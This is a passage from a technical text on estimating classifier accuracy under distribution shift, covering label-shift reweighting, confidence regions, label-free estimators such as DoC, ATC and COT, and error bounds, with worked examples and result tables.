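Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, solve these equations for the weights. Their method works even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the equations have a single solution. With two classes, there is a single solution unless the network predicts class 1 equally often for both. A weak network still makes the answer imprecise. If it were right on 60% of class 1 and 55% of class 2, an error of one percentage point in the share of class 1 predictions would change s by almost seven points.

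*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two of several refinements. One uses the full softmax outputs instead of single predictions. The other, RLLS, pulls the weights towards 1, which gives steadier results on small samples but also pulls the accuracy estimate towards the old source result.

Another family of methods finds the class shares that best explain the softmax outputs. The usual one, EM, starts from the source shares, adjusts every softmax output to them, averages the adjusted outputs to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compared EM with RLLS and with their own method, LEIP. LEIP starts from the class shares among the network's most confident predictions and updates them as it works through the less confident ones. The table shows the mean squared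 error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 50 random shifts, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a strong label shift and 2,500 labelled source images for fitting.

| Method | Uncalibrated network | After calibration by vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 50.1 | – |
| RLLS | 5.27 | 4.07 |
| EM | 14.06 | 0.89 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 0.78 |

The confusion matrix is the safer choice for an uncalibrated network, but EM and LEIP are much more precise after good calibration. Simpler calibration helped less. RLLS still had the lowest error after temperature scaling, which adjusts all classes by one common factor.

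Zhang, Batista and Kanhere also point out that, under label shift, a network's accuracy can't fall below its accuracy on its worst class. Calculating this limit requires no weights. In the example, accuracy must lie between 70% and 95% whatever the mix of classes, apart from sampling error in those two figures.

### What reweighting costs

Weighted examples carry less information than the same number of unweighted ones, because the result depends mostly on the examples with large weights. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

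(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

With 500 examples at weight 0.4 and 500 at weight 1.6, the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,360, or about 735. The 1,000 source examples are therefore about as informative as 735 labeled inputs drawn at random from deployment. In the example with night frames, the effective sample size is only 500.

The formula is approximate because it ignores differences in accuracy between the groups, but it is close in the two-class example. A direct calculation gives the 75% estimate a standard error of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 1.60 for 735 random deployment labels. Under label shift, the tester can recover some of the lost precision by labelling more source examples of the class that has become common. With 200 examples of class 1 and 800 of class 2, the standard error falls to 1.33 points.

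These figures are calculated as if the weights were exact, but the tester estimated the weights from the same data. If the measured 70% accuracy on class 2 was slightly lucky and the true accuracy is 68%, deployment accuracy with the weights fixed would be 73.4% instead of 75%. But the network also assigns more class 2 inputs to class 1 than the tester thought, so the true share of class 1 is 17.5%, which lowers deployment accuracy further, to 72.7%.

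With 1,000 unlabelled deployment inputs, taking all this into account raises the standard error from 1.65 to about 2.35 points and widens the 95% interval from 75% ± 3.2 to 75% ± 4.6 points. The labelled source set then gives about as much precision as 340 random deployment labels, less than half of what the effective sample size suggests. Collecting more unlabelled inputs hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 labelled examples of class 2. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

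### Confidence regions for the weights

The ±4.6 points rely on an approximation for large samples. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct a region of possible weights with a guarantee that holds at any sample size. With K classes, the tester computes a separate confidence interval for each of the K² entries of the confusion matrix and each of the K predicted shares. If the total error allowance is 5%, each interval gets an equal part of it. The region contains all non-negative weights that satisfy two conditions for every class i:

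- With every entry Cᵢⱼ at its upper limit, the left side of the equation reaches at least the lower limit of mᵢ.
- With every entry at its lower limit, the left side is no more than the upper limit of mᵢ.

A standard optimisation method, linear programming, then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight.

In the two-class example, the tester has six intervals, each with an error allowance of 0.83%. If the two shares must also add up to 100%, the share of class 1 can be anywhere from roughly 4% to 36%. Deployment accuracy then lies between about 71% and 79%, before allowing for sampling error in the per-class accuracies of 95% and 70%. This range is wide for 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled inputs because the guarantee doesn't rely on approximations.

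An earlier method by Si and colleagues solves the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers. It can use the upper limit of an entry in one step and the lower limit of the same entry in another, although the entry can have only one value. On artificial data with two classes, its intervals were typically about 1.2 times as long as those of Li, Han and Ma. With 200 or more classes, they were about 1,900 times as long.

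Li, Han and Ma tested their regions on two collections of images, one of news texts, and one of news articles with pictures. For each collection, they combined seven strengths of label shift with eight sample sizes and repeated each of the 56 settings 1,000 times. They built prediction sets meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time, rather than estimating accuracy. Under the strongest shifts, sets built from a single best estimate of the weights contained the correct label less than 90% of the time, while sets that allowed for every weight in the region stayed above 90%. By the same reasoning, a tester who treats estimated weights as exact when estimating accuracy will report an interval that is too narrow.

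### Missing inputs and very large weights

Reweighting can't measure accuracy on kinds of input that never occur in the source data. Suppose 10% of deployment images show snow and no source image does. If the network is right on 90% of the other deployment images, its overall deployment accuracy is between 81% and 91%, depending on its accuracy on the snow images.

The average weight can reveal such a gap. True weights average 1 over the source data when nothing is missing, and 0.9 in this case. Many testers divide the weights by their average to make the estimate steadier, but this hides the gap and amounts to assuming that the network does as well on snow as on everything else. The average is therefore worth checking first. The tester should also look at the deployment inputs with d(x) close to 1, because these have few or no counterparts in the source data.

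Inputs that are merely rare in the source data cause a different problem. Li, Han and Ma also used nuImages, a collection of street scenes for autonomous driving, with objects from Singapore as source data and objects from Boston as deployment data. Trailers made up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.77% in Boston, so each Singapore trailer has a weight of about 26. A random sample of 1,000 Singapore objects contains one or two trailers on average. Each one the network gets wrong lowers estimated accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points.

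With the true class weights, a sample of 1,000 Singapore objects has an effective sample size of about 460. Almost a quarter of such samples contain no trailers, and for those the effective sample size rises to about 770, even though the test is worse. So although a low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the result, a high one doesn't guarantee that the sample includes everything that matters.

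Many testers cap large weights. With a cap of 5, trailers would count for less than 1% of the Boston estimate instead of 3.8%. Capping makes the estimate more stable but moves it towards the network's accuracy on everything except trailers. Labelling more trailers is better, where possible.

### When the assumption about the shift is wrong

As the test-strip example showed, covariate shift and label shift can give different answers from the same data. In the two-class example, 76% of class 1 predictions and 93.3% of class 2 predictions are right in the source data. If the tester assumed covariate shift and kept those rates, the estimated deployment accuracy would be 0.43 × 76% + 0.57 × 93.3%, or about 86% instead of 75%. The 11-point gap is much larger than either confidence interval.

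The data sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, this network must predict class 1 for between 30% and 95% of the inputs. If it predicted class 1 for only 20%, the equation would give class 1 a share of −15%, and unless the sample was very small, something other than the class frequencies must have changed. But any prediction rate between 30% and 95% gives a possible share for class 1, even if the shift is not a label shift.

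A stronger check compares the reweighted source data with the deployment data on properties that were not used to estimate the weights, such as the distribution of confidence scores or the brightness of the images. A mismatch means the weights don't account for the whole shift, but a match doesn't rule out a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

Label shift does not seem to hold in the nuImages experiment. Even with the correct class weights, the prediction sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time. Cars and barriers in Boston probably look different from those in Singapore. The sets built from confidence regions did reach 90%, but only because the regions were wide enough to make up for some of the error.

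Li, Han and Ma confirmed this with artificial data in five classes. They broke the label-shift assumption by spreading out the deployment inputs within each class. With the true weights, the sets contained the correct label 87% of the time. With the confidence region, they contained it 91.3% of the time for a sample of 50 and 87.5% for a sample of 100,000, because more data narrowed the region and removed the accidental protection. A tester therefore can't rely on a wide interval to make up for a wrong assumption.

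### Population change mixed with data faults

In the music streaming case above, reweighting failed when a data fault recorded zero activity for active users. Reweighting gave more weight to source users who really had stopped listening, and they were poor stand-ins for the active users because many of them later cancelled.

Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce the fault on the labelled source data, a method they call counterfactual model testing. Suppose a failed database join has wiped out the ages of 60% of deployment users, and the pipeline has filled in 33 for each of them. The tester proceeds in three steps:

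1. Delete the ages of a random 60% of the source users and fill in 33, as the faulty pipeline would have done.
2. Weight the source users so that they match the deployment users on features that the fault did not affect, such as country and activity.
3. Run the model on the altered records and compute its weighted accuracy from the known labels.

The method also covers outdated values and changed conversion rules. For outdated values, the tester looks up the older values that the source users would have had. When conversion rules have changed, the tester applies the changed rules to the source records.

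In their experiments, Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to real data that already contained changes in population. They tested linear models, decision trees and small neural networks on 12 prediction tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data, and on three time-ordered datasets of cancelled subscriptions, taxi trips and loan defaults. They estimated the weights with a logistic regression and capped them at 5. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

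| Data and fault | Assuming no change | Ordinary reweighting | Reproducing the fault only | Reproducing the fault and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 3.38 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| TableShift, changed rules | 3.32 | 2.42 | 2.66 | 1.62 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 13.45 | 4.87 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
| Subscriptions, outdated values | 12.58 | 4.96 | 12.66 | 3.82 |
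| Loan defaults, missing values | 6.71 | 1.80 | 5.60 | 1.46 |
| Loan defaults, changed rules | 8.63 | 2.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 |

The combined method had the lowest error in every row, but its advantage over ordinary reweighting was sometimes small and depended on the measure of performance. For the F1-score on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change was slightly better than the combined method (off by 2.90 points against 3.39). For the F1-score on subscriptions with outdated values, the combined method was off by 8.46 points, assuming no change by 11.37, and ordinary reweighting by 16.96.

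The main experiments assumed that the tester had identified every fault correctly. In another experiment, with four faults at once, the error grew as more of them went unnoticed. Leest and colleagues did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault, and all the faults were simulated, so the method's accuracy in a real incident is still unknown.

The same simulation can estimate how much repairing a fault would help by comparing the results with and without that fault. In a 12-week illustration with the subscription data, a failed join affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little, and a wrong table of payment types mattered more.

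In week 8 of that illustration, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it. The fall was unrelated to the simulated faults and came as the share of users who cancelled almost doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. Labels arrived only after 37 days, so a team relying on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than five weeks late.

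## Estimating accuracy without deployment labels

A tester who has no deployment labels and no reliable account of how the data have shifted still has the network's outputs on the new inputs. Several families of methods use these outputs to estimate deployment accuracy. Unlabelled inputs are compatible with any accuracy, so each method must add an assumption, usually that some relation between outputs and mistakes is the same in deployment as in the source data.

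### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's mean confidence over the deployment inputs. If a network has a confidence of 0.95 on 400 of 500 inputs and 0.60 on the other 100, its estimated accuracy is (400 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.60)/500 = 88%.

The method assumes that the network is calibrated on the deployment data. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimate is then unbiased. The paper also derives an interval for the batch's accuracy, treating predictions as independent and each one's confidence s as its probability of being correct. The variance of the number of correct predictions is the sum of s(1 − s), which is 43 in the example, so the standard deviation is 6.6 predictions and the 95% interval runs from about 85.4% to 90.6%. The interval accounts for chance but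 not for poor calibration, so an overconfident network produces a narrow interval around an estimate that is too high.

*Difference of confidences* (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows for a network that is already overconfident on source data:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average deployment confidence).

If source accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 94% to 86%, the DoC estimate is 82%, while average confidence alone gives 86%. DoC assumes that the network is exactly as overconfident in deployment as on source data, which is 4 points here. Kivimäki and colleagues state that DoC can improve on average confidence only if overconfidence grows after the shift. That condition is stricter than the formula requires, because in this example DoC is closer to the true accuracy whenever the network is overconfident by more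 than 2 points in deployment, even if that is less than the 4 points on source data.

Guillory and colleagues also used the change in confidence as the input to a regression, which they fitted on artificially shifted copies of the source data. This version assumes the real shift affects confidence and accuracy in the same way as the artificial shifts do.

### The threshold method

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. ATC estimates accuracy from the share of scores below a threshold instead of averaging all the scores. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on source data. The tester sets the threshold so that 10% of source scores fall below it. If 23% of deployment scores fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 77%.

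The network can be right on some inputs below the threshold and wrong on some above it. For example, among 1,000 source inputs, 100 might score below the threshold. If 60 of those predictions are mistakes and another 40 mistakes score above the threshold, the 40 correct predictions below it offset the 40 mistakes above it. ATC's estimate relies on these two counts also being equal in deployment.

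ATC can misestimate accuracy even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated a shift that kept the scores calibrated but made fewer of them high, and ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy as the shift grew. With the score distributions they used, ATC's estimate after the full shift works out at about 81%, when the true accuracy is 84%. The method also needs finely graded scores. A five-nearest-neighbour classifier that chooses between two classes by majority vote has only three possible confidence scores, so often no threshold separates the right share of inputs. In one of their experiments, ATC was off by 22.4 percentage points for such a classifier before any shift had occurred.

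The most dangerous failure leaves the confidence scores unchanged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 deployment images show a redesigned road sign, which the network mistakes for an older sign with a different meaning. The network is as confident about these images as about the others, so 180 of the 200 score above the threshold even though all 200 predictions are wrong. On the other 800 images, which resemble the source data, the network makes 80 mistakes and 80 scores fall below the threshold. In total, 100 of the 1,000 scores fall below the threshold, so ATC still estimates 90% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 72%. The estimates from average confidence and DoC don't change either, and an alarm that monitors confidence can't detect the shift.

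### Why calibration degrades under shift

Developers often calibrate a network by *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw outputs of the last layer by a number T before the softmax. For two classes with raw outputs of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2, but the predicted class stays the same. The developer chooses T using labelled source data.

A network calibrated in this way can lose its calibration even under covariate shift. Suppose half of the source images with a confidence of 0.9 are sharp and half are blurred, and the network is right on 98% of the sharp ones and 82% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy on these images is 90%, so the score is calibrated. If 90% of the images with that score are blurred in deployment, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 82%, or 83.6%. No choice of T on the source data could have prevented this, because temperature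 scaling gives the same confidence to all inputs with the same raw outputs. Training also gives the network no information about how confident to be on kinds of input that never occurred in the source data.

The usual measure of the problem is the *expected calibration error*. The tester groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 65% of the time, the calibration error is 7.5 percentage points. The average confidence of 75% overestimates the accuracy of 72.5% by only 2.5 points, because underconfidence in the second group partly cancels overconfidence in the first. The error of this estimate cannot exceed the calibration error on the same predictions.

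Kivimäki and colleagues found that calibration error and the error of accuracy estimates usually rise together. They tested seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on artificial data with covariate shift, using batches of 500 inputs. After calibration on source data, the correlation between calibration error and the error of average confidence was 0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other. The corresponding correlations were 0.95 and 0.99 for DoC, but only 0.26 and 0.61 for ATC.

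The same shift could greatly worsen one model's calibration and hardly affect another's. In the second scenario, a logistic regression's calibration error rose from 0.1 points on source data to 27.2 points under the strongest shift, where its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 26.8 points. Under the same shift, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had a calibration error of only 0.8 points, and its accuracy estimate was off by 1.0 point, about what chance alone causes in a batch of 500. Measuring calibration error requires deployment labels, so a tester without them can't use it to tell these cases apart.

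### Operational calibration: repairing confidence with a few labels

In *Operational Calibration*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2019) use some deployment labels to correct the confidence of individual predictions without changing the predictions. They observed that a network's mistakes lie close together in the output space of its last hidden layer, so one wrong answer is a reason to lower the confidence of predictions for similar inputs.

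The method groups the deployment inputs into clusters and labels the input at the centre of each. Within a cluster it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that spreads what it learns from labelled points to their neighbours. The similarity of two inputs is

k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between their hidden-layer outputs and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. If the only label in a cluster shows that a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 was wrong, the correction at that point is −0.95. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.6 times this correction, so its confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.33. A final step keeps the result between 0 and 1.

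The printed formulas give every input an initial uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1. Restricting such a wide distribution to the range from 0 to 1 would turn a confidence of 0.95 into about 0.54 for any input far from all labeled inputs, so the researchers' program presumably starts with a smaller uncertainty.

The next input to label is the one with the lowest value of

|corrected confidence − λ| / (standard deviation of the corrected confidence),

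where λ is the confidence at which acting on a prediction breaks even. If a wrong prediction costs four times as much as a right one gains, λ is 0.8. The labels therefore go to uncertain inputs where the correction could change a decision, not to a random sample.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested operational calibration on six tasks and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In one task, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 93.2% to 47.1% accuracy when used on a similar collection with larger images. Operational calibration reduced its Brier score from 0.474 to 0.101, while temperature scaling with the same labels reduced it to 0.387. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.121 with the same hidden-layer outputs, so most of the gain seems to come from using those outputs rather than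 from the Gaussian process.

The researchers used 480 to 5,000 labels per task to obtain these scores. They also report that in some difficult tasks, using far fewer labels removed 71% to 97% of the mistakes made with confidence above 0.9. This is a good use of labels for a system that must decide which predictions to act on, but it guarantees little about estimates of accuracy. A Brier score of 0.101 ensures only that average confidence is within 32 points (the square root of 0.101) of accuracy, whereas a random sample of 480 labels measures an accuracy of 73% to within 4 points.

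### Agreement between networks

Another approach is to train a second network on the same source data with a different random seed, and compare the two networks' predictions on the deployment inputs. The share of inputs on which they disagree is the estimated error rate. This approach appears as *generalized disagreement equality* (GDE) in a comparison with FRAP, a newer method described below.

GDE assumes that networks trained this way are calibrated as a group. If 70% of them choose a class for certain inputs, that class must be correct for 70% of those inputs. But networks with the same training data and design may make the same mistakes after a shift, as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose each of two networks is wrong on 20% of inputs, and on 15% both give the same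 wrong answer. Each is then wrong alone on 5%, so they disagree on 10%, and GDE estimates their accuracy at 90% instead of 80%. The estimate would be correct if they gave the same wrong answer on 10% of inputs and each was wrong alone on another 10%.

*Agreement-on-the-line*, which Baek and colleagues described in 2022, estimates deployment accuracy using the agreement between pairs of networks in a large set. On a number of shifts, networks with higher source accuracy also have higher deployment accuracy, and the relationship is close to a straight line once both accuracies are transformed with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Baek and colleagues found that in these cases, source and deployment agreement follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the tester can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a network's deployment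 accuracy from its source accuracy.

For example, one pair of networks agrees on 90% of source inputs and 75% of deployment inputs, and another pair on 80% and 60%. After conversion, the line through these points has a slope of 0.957 and an intercept of −0.552. For a network with 85% source accuracy, the estimated deployment accuracy is

Φ(0.957 × Φ⁻¹(0.85) − 0.552) = 67%.

The tester needs many pairs of networks, partly to check that the points form a line. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line, which has been observed but not proved. This assumption can fail when a shift makes every network give the same wrong answer, which raises agreement and lowers accuracy.

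### Distance to the decision boundary

A decision boundary separates inputs that a network assigns to different classes. Aries, a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2022, estimates how close each input is to a boundary by running the network repeatedly with some neurons randomly switched off. If the prediction keeps changing, the input is probably near a boundary.

The tester groups the source inputs by how stable their predictions are and measures accuracy in each group. Suppose a network is right on 98% of stable inputs and 70% of unstable ones. If 40% of deployment inputs are unstable, the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%. This method reweights the source data by stability alone, and it assumes that equally stable predictions are equally likely to be right in both datasets. The redesigned road sign could violate this assumption, because a network's predictions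 can be stable but wrong.

Hu and colleagues reported errors in estimated accuracy of 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points on artificially altered images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These figures are specific to the benchmarks of the time and are weak evidence of how large the errors would be under natural shifts.

### The mix of predicted classes

Confidence-based methods ignore how often the network predicts each class. Lu and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that uses this information, *confidence optimal transport* (COT). It assigns a class to every deployment input so that the classes occur in the same proportions as in the source data. Each assignment gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the assigned class. COT finds the assignments with the lowest average score and uses that average as the estimated error rate.

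Suppose the source data contain two classes in equal numbers, and the network assigns eight of ten deployment inputs to class A and two to class B, always with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. COT must assign five inputs to each class, so it moves three of the inputs predicted as A to class B. Those three each have an estimated error of 0.9, and the other seven each have 0.1. The average is 0.34, so the estimated accuracy is 66%. COT assumes that class frequencies have not shifted. If they haven't, the network must have misclassified at least three inputs, and 90% accuracy is impossible. But if eight of the ten inputs do belong to class A, the low estimate is a false alarm.

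Average confidence corresponds to assigning each input its predicted class, which always gives the lowest transport cost, so COT's estimate can never be higher than average confidence. Zang and colleagues use the same comparison to explain why average confidence tends to overestimate the accuracy of radar detectors, which classify echoes as targets or clutter (unwanted reflections from the surroundings). Their estimator, POT, also measures the transport cost between the detector's outputs and the class frequencies in training, and a variant, TPOT, limits the effect of unusually high costs. They report that both outperformed earlier label-free methods on measured radar data under shifts of different severity. The assumption that class frequencies match those in training needs particular care here, since the number of targets can change as quickly as the clutter.

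Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, combine confidence with *dispersity*, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. The measure they recommend puts the softmax outputs for n inputs and k classes into a table P with one row per input, and computes

‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, k) × n),

where ‖P‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. With four inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain and assigns two inputs to each class. It is 0.71 if the network is certain but assigns all four to one class, and 0.5 if it gives every input equal probabilities.

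To convert the score into an accuracy estimate, the tester needs labelled datasets with other shifts and must assume that the relation between score and accuracy also holds for the unlabelled data. Deng and colleagues compared 12 measures on CIFAR-10, bird photographs, corrupted ImageNet images and images with three-dimensional changes. Measures that combine confidence and dispersity generally followed accuracy most closely, and the nuclear norm was the most reliable. ATC and DoC did well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet images but less well on the other two collections for some networks. The researchers judged the measures by R², which shows how well a score predicts accuracy across datasets, not how many points off a single estimate will be. They also warn that the combined measures can fail when some classes are much more common than others.

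### Calibrating each class separately

A single threshold works badly if the network is overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class. If a network is right on 95% of its "benign" predictions and 60% of its "malignant" ones, the class-wise version of ATC sets one threshold with 5% of the "benign" scores below it and another with 40% of the "malignant" scores below it. It assumes that the share of scores below each threshold still matches the error rate for that class after the shift.

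The researchers tested the class-wise versions on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial corruptions, and on skin-lesion images from seven other collections. Class-wise thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, or from 4.45 to 2.93 points when temperature scaling was applied first. DoC's error fell less, from 10.40 to 9.76 points. The class-wise versions can also estimate measures such as the F1-score, but less accurately, with an average error of 13.95 points on a scale of 0 to 100, down from 21.25. When the CIFAR-10 test images came only from the two rarest classes, the average error in estimated accuracy was still 21.7 points, down from 27.0.

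### Using other models as a reference

If the deployed network's own outputs are unreliable after a shift, a model with broader training may help. FRAP, from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, uses CLIP or SigLIP, two public models trained on large collections of images with captions. It works in four steps:

1. Run both models on the deployment images, and choose a temperature for the public model that brings its probabilities as close as possible to those of the deployed network.
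2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the deployed network's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products to get a score.
4. Set a threshold on labelled source data and count low scores in deployment, as in ATC.

FRAP assumes that this score has the same relation to mistakes in both datasets. The public model makes this more plausible if it works well on the new kind of image, but it adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the model being tested. Better calibration of the public model didn't always help. A fixed temperature often calibrated CLIP better than the one FRAP chose, yet the accuracy estimates were slightly worse, with an average error of 6.61 points instead of 6.53. With SigLIP, the fixed temperature gave clearly better estimates, with an average error of 5.65 points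 instead of 7.32.

*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, a method for organisations that must choose among many new models. It learns from a pool of models whose accuracy on various shifted datasets is already known. For each model and dataset, it summarises the differences between training and test data and learns to predict accuracy from this summary. It also represents each model by a short list of numbers, which lets it adapt to a new model without retraining the whole evaluator. The method covers image classification and the translation of questions into database queries. Pham and colleagues report stable and accurate estimates with much less work than evaluating each model separately. The evaluator's training data consist largely of generated shifts, such as changes of lighting, background or weather, so the tester must assume that both the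 new model and the real shift resemble those in the pool.

### A bound instead of an estimate

All the methods above give a *point estimate*, which can be too high or too low. A tester who must show that accuracy is at least 80% needs a lower bound. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg introduced *disagreement discrepancy* (Dis²), which provides such a bound under an explicit condition.

The method trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the network on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment data. Detectron, described above, uses a similar idea to detect harmful shifts. With n source and m deployment inputs, the bound is

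deployment error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement in deployment − critic's disagreement on source data) + √((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ)/(2nm)).

The last term allows for chance, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails by chance alone. Suppose source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with the network on 25% of deployment inputs and 3% of source inputs. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound on the error is 8 + (25 − 3) + 4.8 = 34.8%, so accuracy is at least 65.2%.

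The correct labelling can be thought of as another classifier, and the network's error is how often the two disagree. Deployment error therefore exceeds source error by exactly the correct labelling's discrepancy. Apart from chance, the bound holds if the same labelling rule applies to both datasets and this discrepancy is no larger than that of the worst critic the tester can find.

In the road-sign example, this is reasonable if the network's hidden layer represents the redesigned sign differently from the old one. A critic can then change its prediction for the new sign only, which lowers the bound by up to 20 points. The bound can fail if the hidden layer represents both signs identically, because the critic can't separate them.

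*ODD* (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy; Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses a weakness in how Dis² trains its critic. Where source and deployment inputs overlap, the critic must both agree and disagree with the network on the same kind of input, which can make the bound needlessly low. ODD trains a classifier to tell source from deployment inputs and gives less weight to disagreement on inputs that look like source data. It also assumes that, in the overlapping region, the network makes no more mistakes on deployment data than on source data.

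The table gives their results on image datasets and one dataset of online comments, with δ = 1%. A critic can use the network's last hidden layer or its raw outputs. A bound should be at or below the true accuracy in nearly every case.

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | At or below true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| DoC | 10.5 points | 16% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
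| COT | 7.0 points | 25% |
| Dis², hidden layer | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Dis², raw outputs | 15.3 points | 99% |
| ODD, hidden layer | 25.4 points | 99% |
| ODD, raw outputs | 11.9 points | 93% |

The point estimates were closer to the true accuracy but usually too high. Average confidence was too high in 90% of cases, while an unbiased estimate would be too high in about half. ODD gave tighter bounds than Dis², but when it used the raw outputs, its bounds held less often than the intended 99% of the time. When these bounds failed, they overestimated accuracy by 2.9 points on average.

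These figures exclude networks trained to make source and deployment data look alike internally. On those networks, the bounds from the raw-output versions of Dis² and ODD held in only 75% and 73% of cases, respectively. Such training can remove the differences a critic needs, so a tester should find out how the developers trained the network before relying on either bound.

### No estimator wins everywhere

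Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 18 combinations of image collection and shift. The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for all 18 combinations together and for four of them. COTT is a version of COT that counts high transport costs instead of averaging them.

| Method | All 18 | Digits | CIFAR-10, natural shift | ImageNet, natural shift | Satellite images |
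|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 1.97 | 11.54 | 5.81 | 4.00 |
| DoC | 12.70 | 1.96 | 11.54 | 6.28 | 3.63 |
| GDE | 14.87 | 25.05 | 7.04 | 6.27 | 6.04 |
| ATC | 8.45 | 10.27 | 12.00 | 2.45 | 2.60 |
| COT | 7.65 | 6.04 | 11.17 | 3.38 | 8.02 |
| COTT | 6.72 | 13.81 | 11.96 | 1.91 | 8.76 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 12.42 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 3.42 |

FRAP with CLIP had the lowest overall error, but it and COTT each came first in six of the 18 cases. FRAP's lead depends on the four CIFAR cases. Without them, its average error is 6.9 points and COTT's is 5.2. On digits, the two simplest methods were far better than either.

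Other studies rank the estimators differently. ATC clearly outperformed average confidence in Mishra and Liu's experiments, but Kivimäki and colleagues found the reverse. In their two scenarios, average confidence after calibration had mean errors of 1.3 and 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 and 12.6 for ATC. Their classifiers often stayed well calibrated on the artificial data, which favours average confidence, while large image networks tend to become overconfident after a shift. A tester therefore can't choose an estimator from a published ranking unless the ranking comes from similar models and shifts.

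### Testing an estimator on past shifts

Many organisations have data from earlier shifts, such as previous winters, other hospitals or older cameras, that have since been labelled. A tester can apply each estimator to these data without using the labels, keeping thresholds and temperatures fixed on the source data, and then compare the estimates with the true accuracy. The batches should be the same size as those in use, because an estimator that works on 10,000 inputs may be too erratic on 500.

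An estimator should first be compared, on past shifts, with the assumption that accuracy hasn't changed. If accuracy fell by an average of 3 points in those shifts and the estimator was off by an average of 4, the old test result was the better estimate. The past shifts should include some large drops in accuracy, because an estimator that always returns the source accuracy will have small errors when accuracy barely changes. Artificial corruptions are a poor substitute for natural shifts. In the FRAP experiments, ATC's errors on four image datasets of animals and objects were 5.4 to 6.9 points under artificial corruption and 9.7 to 11.1 points under natural shifts.

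Past errors can also provide a safety margin. Suppose the tester chose an estimator in advance and tried it on 19 past shifts, and its largest overestimate was 6 points. If the new shift is equally likely to hold any rank when all 20 are ordered by overestimate, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest. If the new estimate is 84%, the tester can then be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 78%. With four past shifts, the same reasoning gives 80% confidence. The reasoning doesn't apply to a new kind of shift, such as the first redesigned road sign, so the tester needs deployment labels for it.

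## Bounding the failure rate when failures are rare or the shift is only partly known

The estimates so far suit networks that fail on several per cent of inputs. A network that controls an emergency brake may have to fail far less often, and a tester may then see no failures in thousands of tests. The tester can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and can extend that bound to deployment data if the shift is limited.

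### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

If a network fails on a share φ of inputs, it passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − φ)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of φ at which this probability is 5%:

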